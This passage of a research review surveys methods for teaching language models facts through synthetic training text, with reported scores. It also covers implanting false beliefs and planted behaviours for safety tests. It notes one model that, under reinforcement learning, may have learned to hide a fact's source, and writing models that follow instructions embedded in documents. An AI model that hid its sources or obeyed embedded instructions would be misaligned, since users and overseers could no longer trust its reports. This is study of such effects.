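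A fourth version could test directly whether training favours the broader lesson. As in the work on bad medical advice, researchers would penalise any change in the model's answers to prompts without a disclaimer. The penalty would almost guarantee that belief stays low, so they would measure the loss on the documents instead. If the loss falls as far as it does without the penalty, the narrower lesson predicts the documents equally well. The researchers would then remove the penalty and continue training. If belief rose, this would show that training moves the model towards the broader lesson even after it has learned the narrower one.

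The scores should include the model's probabilities as well as its answers. In the study of capitals, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases after one round of training on false capitals, but its average margin in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. A denial that left margins this small would appear to have worked but be close to failing.

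## Changes to data and training that improve recall

To get a model to answer questions about a set of documents, a developer can change the training text or the training method. Changing the text has produced the largest gains. Usually a language model rewrites the documents hundreds or thousands of times, so that each fact appears in many wordings and after many different cues.

### Active Reading

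Lin and colleagues raised recall from 16% to 66% with a method called Active Reading. A language model reads a document and proposes ways to study it. For an article about the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, it proposed a timeline of the recipients, a song containing their names, and associations with people the reader already knows. The model then carries out each proposal separately, and the results become the training set. In one version, the model also receives a description of the coming test and first imagines the questions on it.

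The test used obscure questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, whose answers appear in Wikipedia. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated question-answer pairs | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, test not described | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3% |
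| None, but with the article in the prompt | 65.9% |

Lin and colleagues think Active Reading's advantage came from diversity, because its texts about an article had fewer word sequences in common. This fits the results from invented biographies, where varied wording and order stopped a small model from tying facts to the wrong cues. Neither the amount of text nor coverage of the answers explains the advantage. Each generated set had about four billion words, and on a sample of 100 questions, the question-answer pairs covered slightly more of the answers than Active Reading did.

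The method helped less with questions that require reasoning. On questions about companies' financial filings, accuracy was 10.5% after training on the original documents and 26.8% with the method. The untrained model scored 44.4% when the relevant filing was in its prompt.

The method also requires a lot of generated text. The four billion words came from about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles. Applying the method to all of Wikipedia produced a trillion tokens and raised accuracy on the full SimpleQA set from 7.3% to 23.5%. That beat Llama 3.1 405B, a model about fifty times larger, but most of the answers were still wrong.

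### EntiGraph

EntiGraph, the method in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), uses the contents of each document to generate varied texts. GPT-4 lists the people, places and concepts in the document, then writes about how each pair or triple of them relates. For the Halvern article, one text might discuss Ilse Tarrow and the timber roof, and another the jury and the coast.

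"Synthetic continued pretraining" used a language model to write new text about how the entities in each document relate to one another. This expanded QuALITY, a set of 265 articles and short books with multiple-choice questions, from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. Training on the new text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Each question has four options, so if the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, the share of answers it knew rose from about 19% to 42%. Training on the original documents made accuracy lower than it was before training, and training on paraphrases raised it only slowly.

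The rewrites are supposed to add no facts, so it may seem odd that they help. Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model in which a document links some pairs of entities directly and others only through a chain. If an article links Tarrow to a library in one paragraph and the library to the prize in another, a model trained on it may learn both links without connecting Tarrow to the prize. Each synthetic text picks a random pair and, if a chain joins them, states the missing links. After t texts, the share of pairs that the trained model knows is roughly

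A(t) = p + C · (1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of pairs linked in the original text, and C is the further share that chains can supply. The sum is over groups of pairs, where μₖ is the share of pairs in group k and aₖ is the chance that a single text adds a given pair from that group. Pairs that many chains pass through appear early and others appear much later, so accuracy rises quickly at first and then slows.

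The formula also has a ceiling, because rewriting cannot connect entities that the source never connects. In a very large random network where each entity has two outgoing links on average, C is about 0.63. The formula fits the measured scores closely, but this is only weak evidence for the explanation because a sum of this kind could fit many smooth curves.

### How much the rewriting method matters

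The choice between these methods probably matters less than whether a developer rewrites the documents at all. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, used just seven fixed prompts, which asked for things like a mind map, a case study or a discussion between two readers. They compared the result with other methods on QuALITY and on 200 short Wikipedia passages from a question set called SQuAD:

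| Method | SQuAD | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| Rephrasing | 86.9% | not tested |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.6% | 52.3% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% |
| EntiGraph | not tested | 56.2% |
| Seven prompts | 91.3% | 57.0% |

On SQuAD, the synthetic text was 4,000 times as long as the original. At that scale, even training on rephrased passages brought the model's score close to 91.4%, which was its score before this training when it had the passages in its prompt. Cleverer rewriting may have had little to add because the passages are short and each question asks for a phrase from one of them.

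Active Reading did worse than EntiGraph on QuALITY, although a stronger model wrote EntiGraph's text. When Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on the output of each strategy that Active Reading proposed for five documents, many scored no better than the untrained model. This may be because some strategies are poor ways to teach specific facts, such as using a song about an award's recipients to teach who received it in 2010.

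SEAL uses reinforcement learning to reward the writing model when its text leads to correct answers. In tests, it did best with small amounts of text but reached only 74.2% with the full amount, apparently because the rewarded texts had become too similar. Diversity therefore matters even when each text is good for training.

Slocum and colleagues found that, for a single claim, diversity in the training text mattered mainly when the model had to use the claim in other contexts. Paraphrases may have been enough for direct questions because the model had only one claim to learn, whereas each article in Lin and colleagues' experiment contained many facts.

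Developers of a narrow question-answering system might therefore save some money by using fewer kinds of document, but those who want a model to act on a fact probably shouldn't. The saving would be small for a single claim, since Slocum and colleagues could generate 40,000 documents for about $16 with a cheaper model than their usual one.

### Adding questions and answers

Rewriting documents gives a model more ways to store a fact, while question-answer pairs also give it practice in retrieving one. Jiang and colleagues trained on documents and related pairs for three passes, changing only the order. Putting the pairs before their documents worked better, whether the researchers grouped the repeated copies together or cycled through the whole set. Their improved version starts with pairs alone and then trains on pairs and documents together.

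A model may absorb documents better once it has learned how it will be asked about their contents. Similarly, in the experiment with invented capitals, practice on one set of countries let a small model retrieve facts about another set. The 2024 models had little training on questions, so a current chat model may gain less from seeing questions before documents.

Mixing the two kinds of data now looks better than using either alone. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million synthetic tokens about QuALITY. Accuracy levelled off with either kind alone, but kept rising with equal amounts of question-answer pairs and Active Reading documents, reaching 67.0%. This was slightly better than retrieval, in which the model without this training receives passages that a search system finds for each question.

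Han and colleagues also trained a model on the QuALITY documents mixed with question-answer pairs about medical records, which can't have taught it anything about the QuALITY stories. It still did better than a model trained on the documents alone. The medical pairs must have helped the model use what it had learned from the documents, which is evidence that failed retrieval is one cause of weak recall. Pairs about the stories themselves helped more, so they presumably taught facts as well.

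The gain may depend on how closely the generated pairs match the test, which asked for a short explanation before each answer. The pairs contained such explanations, and accuracy was poor when the researchers left them out. This match could also explain why pairs beat Active Reading here when the 8B model wrote both, although Lin and colleagues had found the reverse.

The two studies also disagree about whether it helps to have a stronger model write the training text. In Han and colleagues' experiments, text from a 70B model improved training on documents but hardly changed training on pairs. Lin and colleagues' 8B model learned slightly less from the 70B model's documents than from its own (62.3% against 66.3%). It seems sensible to test both writing models on a small sample before paying for the full set.

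### Questions about poorly stored facts

Training on questions can harm recall if the model has barely stored the answers. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned models on questions about true facts that had all appeared in pretraining. Models fine-tuned on obscure facts did worse on later factual questions than models fine-tuned on well-known ones.

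One explanation is that the model can't recall the answer from the name in the question, so it learns to ignore the name and give a generic answer of the right type. For example, a model trained on questions about hundreds of obscure architects might learn to answer "Which city was Ilse Tarrow born in?" by naming any large city. It may then do the same for architects whose birthplaces it knows.

This seems to conflict with training on questions before documents, when the model can't yet know the answers. But Jiang and colleagues' models were then trained on the documents, which gave them a chance to store the missing facts. When question training comes last, a cautious developer could first check which facts the model can complete in the documents' own words, then train it on questions about those facts.

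### Passages that generated questions miss

A model can't learn a fact from question-answer pairs if none of them mention it. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) traced generated questions and other requests back to the passages that supported them, using three document collections, five kinds of prompt, and 4,000 to 65,000 generated examples per collection.

The examples eventually drew on 75% to 94% of the text. Most of that coverage came early, and later examples kept returning to the same passages. Using different prompts didn't solve the problem. On the smallest collection, 55% to 68% of the text used by either of two prompts was used by both. Having a larger model write the examples sometimes increased coverage, but the same pattern remained.

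Formatting also affects which passages get questions. Alimaskina and colleagues put the line "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above paragraphs that had attracted few questions, and the share of questions about them rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. Leftover web code scattered through the documents drew more than half of the questions in many tests, and up to 94% in one. If a company converts its archive from PDF files, page headers could similarly draw most of the questions used to train its model.

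Assigning each question a particular sentence reduces this bias. The text also needs cleaning because the model that writes the answers often follows instructions it finds in a document. A simple filter for such passages lowered the rate from 88% to 13% while keeping nearly all the clean text.

Better coverage won't be enough on its own, as the question-answer pairs in Lin and colleagues' study showed.

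### Inject, Align, Recover

Staged training tries to store the facts first, then teach the model to answer questions, and finally undo some of the damage. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, use this procedure:

1. *Inject:* the model learns to reproduce documents from a prompt, such as the document's opening, a summary or a general instruction. The loss covers only the document text it has to produce.
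2. *Align:* the model trains on question-answer pairs about the documents, with the loss on the answers alone.
3. *Recover:* the researchers blend the trained weights with the original ones.

In its simplest form, the blend is

θ = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the trained ones, and λ for the share of the change to keep. They tried twelve blends of various kinds and chose one on separate validation questions.

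The full procedure raised accuracy on questions about the documents by an average of 3.6 percentage points over training on question-answer pairs alone, and it raised the average score on general tests by 12.1 points. In the clearest case, Qwen3-4B answered 50.5% of the document questions correctly, compared with 42.4% after training on the pairs alone.

Some of the gain in recall comes from more training. When Kou and colleagues gave the question-only models as many tokens as the first two stages use, accuracy rose by four to five points on one document collection, which was roughly half of Qwen's gain there. On the other collection, the extra training didn't help and lowered Qwen's score.

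The scores also count partly correct answers. On one collection, Qwen3-4B scored 70.6% before any training, so many of those questions evidently didn't require new knowledge. The method is probably most useful to a developer who needs the model to keep its general abilities, since the improvement there was much larger than the improvement in recall.

### Learning rate and ordinary text

Training a model on more documents can reduce its recall. When Lin and colleagues added Active Reading texts covering 4 times, and then 16 times, as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. The wrong answers were often close. For example, one model answered that Geoffrey Hinton received the Rosenblatt award in 2010, but he won it in another year.

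Two changes restored the lost accuracy. The researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.00001 to 0.0003. They also mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text, which reduced the target articles' share of the training text from 80% to 2.5%, and recall recovered as the share fell. Because they kept the number of steps on the target articles at 5,000, training at the 2.5% share took 200,000 steps in total.

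It's unclear why text unrelated to the questions helps a model recall the answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that it either restores a general ability that recall depends on or makes the model more receptive to new facts.

SDF uses ordinary web text and the document tag for a different purpose, to limit how often the model brings up the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues tried several alternatives to the tag, such as excluding a summary or the first third of each document from the loss. The tag gave a good balance between keeping unwanted mentions rare and having the model strongly accept the fact. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions on web text also reduced mentions, but less effectively.

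A developer who wants the model to use a fact unprompted may do better without the tag or the web text. One team that uses SDF for safety tests got its largest gains by placing the prompts from its tests at the start of the training documents, but this badly damaged some models' ability to act as chat assistants. When training was fixed at about 20 million tokens, three passes over a smaller set of documents often worked better than one pass over a larger set.

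The same team found that its writing model had used the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times. To fix this, it listed overused names in the prompt and supplied random ones. Reading a handful of documents before generating thousands takes little effort and would catch many problems, though it might miss an overused name.

### Moving a belief between checkpoints

Developers usually apply SDF to a finished chat model, which can damage what the model learned in its later training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose training on the documents at an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and moving the result. They call this grafting. They train a LoRA adapter on the base model, which has had only pretraining, and add the resulting change in weights to the chat model:

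θ_grafted = θ_chat + Δ

The change Δ is cheap to reuse, because it can be added to any later version of the same model without more training.

Grafting mainly reduces side effects. After ordinary SDF, models start to treat unrelated fictional things as real. These are the probabilities that versions of Qwen3-14B gave to an entity being real, after training on documents about invented companies and people:

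| Entity | Before training | Ordinary SDF | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the documents | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner* | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Harry Potter | 1% | 55% | 25% |

When Nutter and colleagues implanted five false facts, grafting was slightly less effective than ordinary SDF, with a belief score of 82 out of 100 compared with 93. But it avoided 94% of the loss in general ability and 73% of the increase in belief in made-up entities. The difference in effectiveness could be much larger for planted behaviours. Llama 3.3 70B scored 42.5 for showing the intended behaviour after grafting and 74.6 after ordinary SDF, although further training nearly closed the gap.

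The document tag also helps the model distinguish fact from fiction. After ordinary SDF with the tag, Qwen gave made-up entities a 28% chance of being real, compared with 59% without it, but it also showed the planted behaviour less. Grafting is therefore a good choice for a researcher who needs the rest of the model to stay normal, but a poor one for a developer whose only problem is low recall. It requires the base model, which some developers don't release.

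### Putting the fact back in the prompt

Prompt-conditioned SDF leaves each new fact in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to store it. The model learns to treat whatever appears inside a special tag as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger generated about 10,000 false facts and kept 200 to 500 documents for each. Every training example started with the tagged fact, which was excluded from the loss, followed by a document written as if the fact were true.

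They then tested Qwen3-8B with new facts in the tag. An answer counted as belief only if the model used the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source:

| Facts in training | Belief rate on new facts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

Beyond the first hundred facts, each tenfold increase in their number raised belief by about ten percentage points. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief was lower for facts from two public datasets.

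The model did nearly as well on questions about a fact's consequences as models trained separately on 10,000 documents about each fact. It did worse when a user challenged its answer twice and claimed that authoritative sources disagreed. It also did worse on events after its pretraining data ended, where it tended to attribute the fact to the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source. The model then scored higher on several tests of belief, but the reward was almost the same as the test score, so the model may have learned to hide where the fact came from. The method suits researchers who want to test many beliefs with one model. It is little help to a company that wants a model to answer questions without the relevant document in the prompt.

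### Remedies on negated documents

Slocum and colleagues tested disclaimers using varied documents and chats, so variety and a question-like format aren't enough to make a model treat denied claims as false.

The experiments with Active Reading, EntiGraph, mixed data, staged training, grafted false facts and prompt-conditioned SDF all used documents that present their contents as true. A method that improves recall, if applied carelessly to negated documents, could make a model more likely to believe the claims they deny. For example, a model asked to write a song about the Halvern article might leave out the notice that the article is fabricated, which would turn a negated document into a positive one.

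Rewriting could also solve the problem if the model doing the rewriting takes the notice into account. It could turn one distant disclaimer into hundreds of sentences saying that Ilse Tarrow did not win, and such local negation already works much better than a warning. Question-answer pairs may be even more promising. In the pair "Did Ilse Tarrow win the 2019 Halvern Prize?" and "No, that report was fabricated", the loss is computed only on the denial, and the question is one a user might ask.

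A fair test would need questions that don't resemble the pairs, since a model could learn to answer no to that one question and still mention Tarrow's prize when asked to write her biography.
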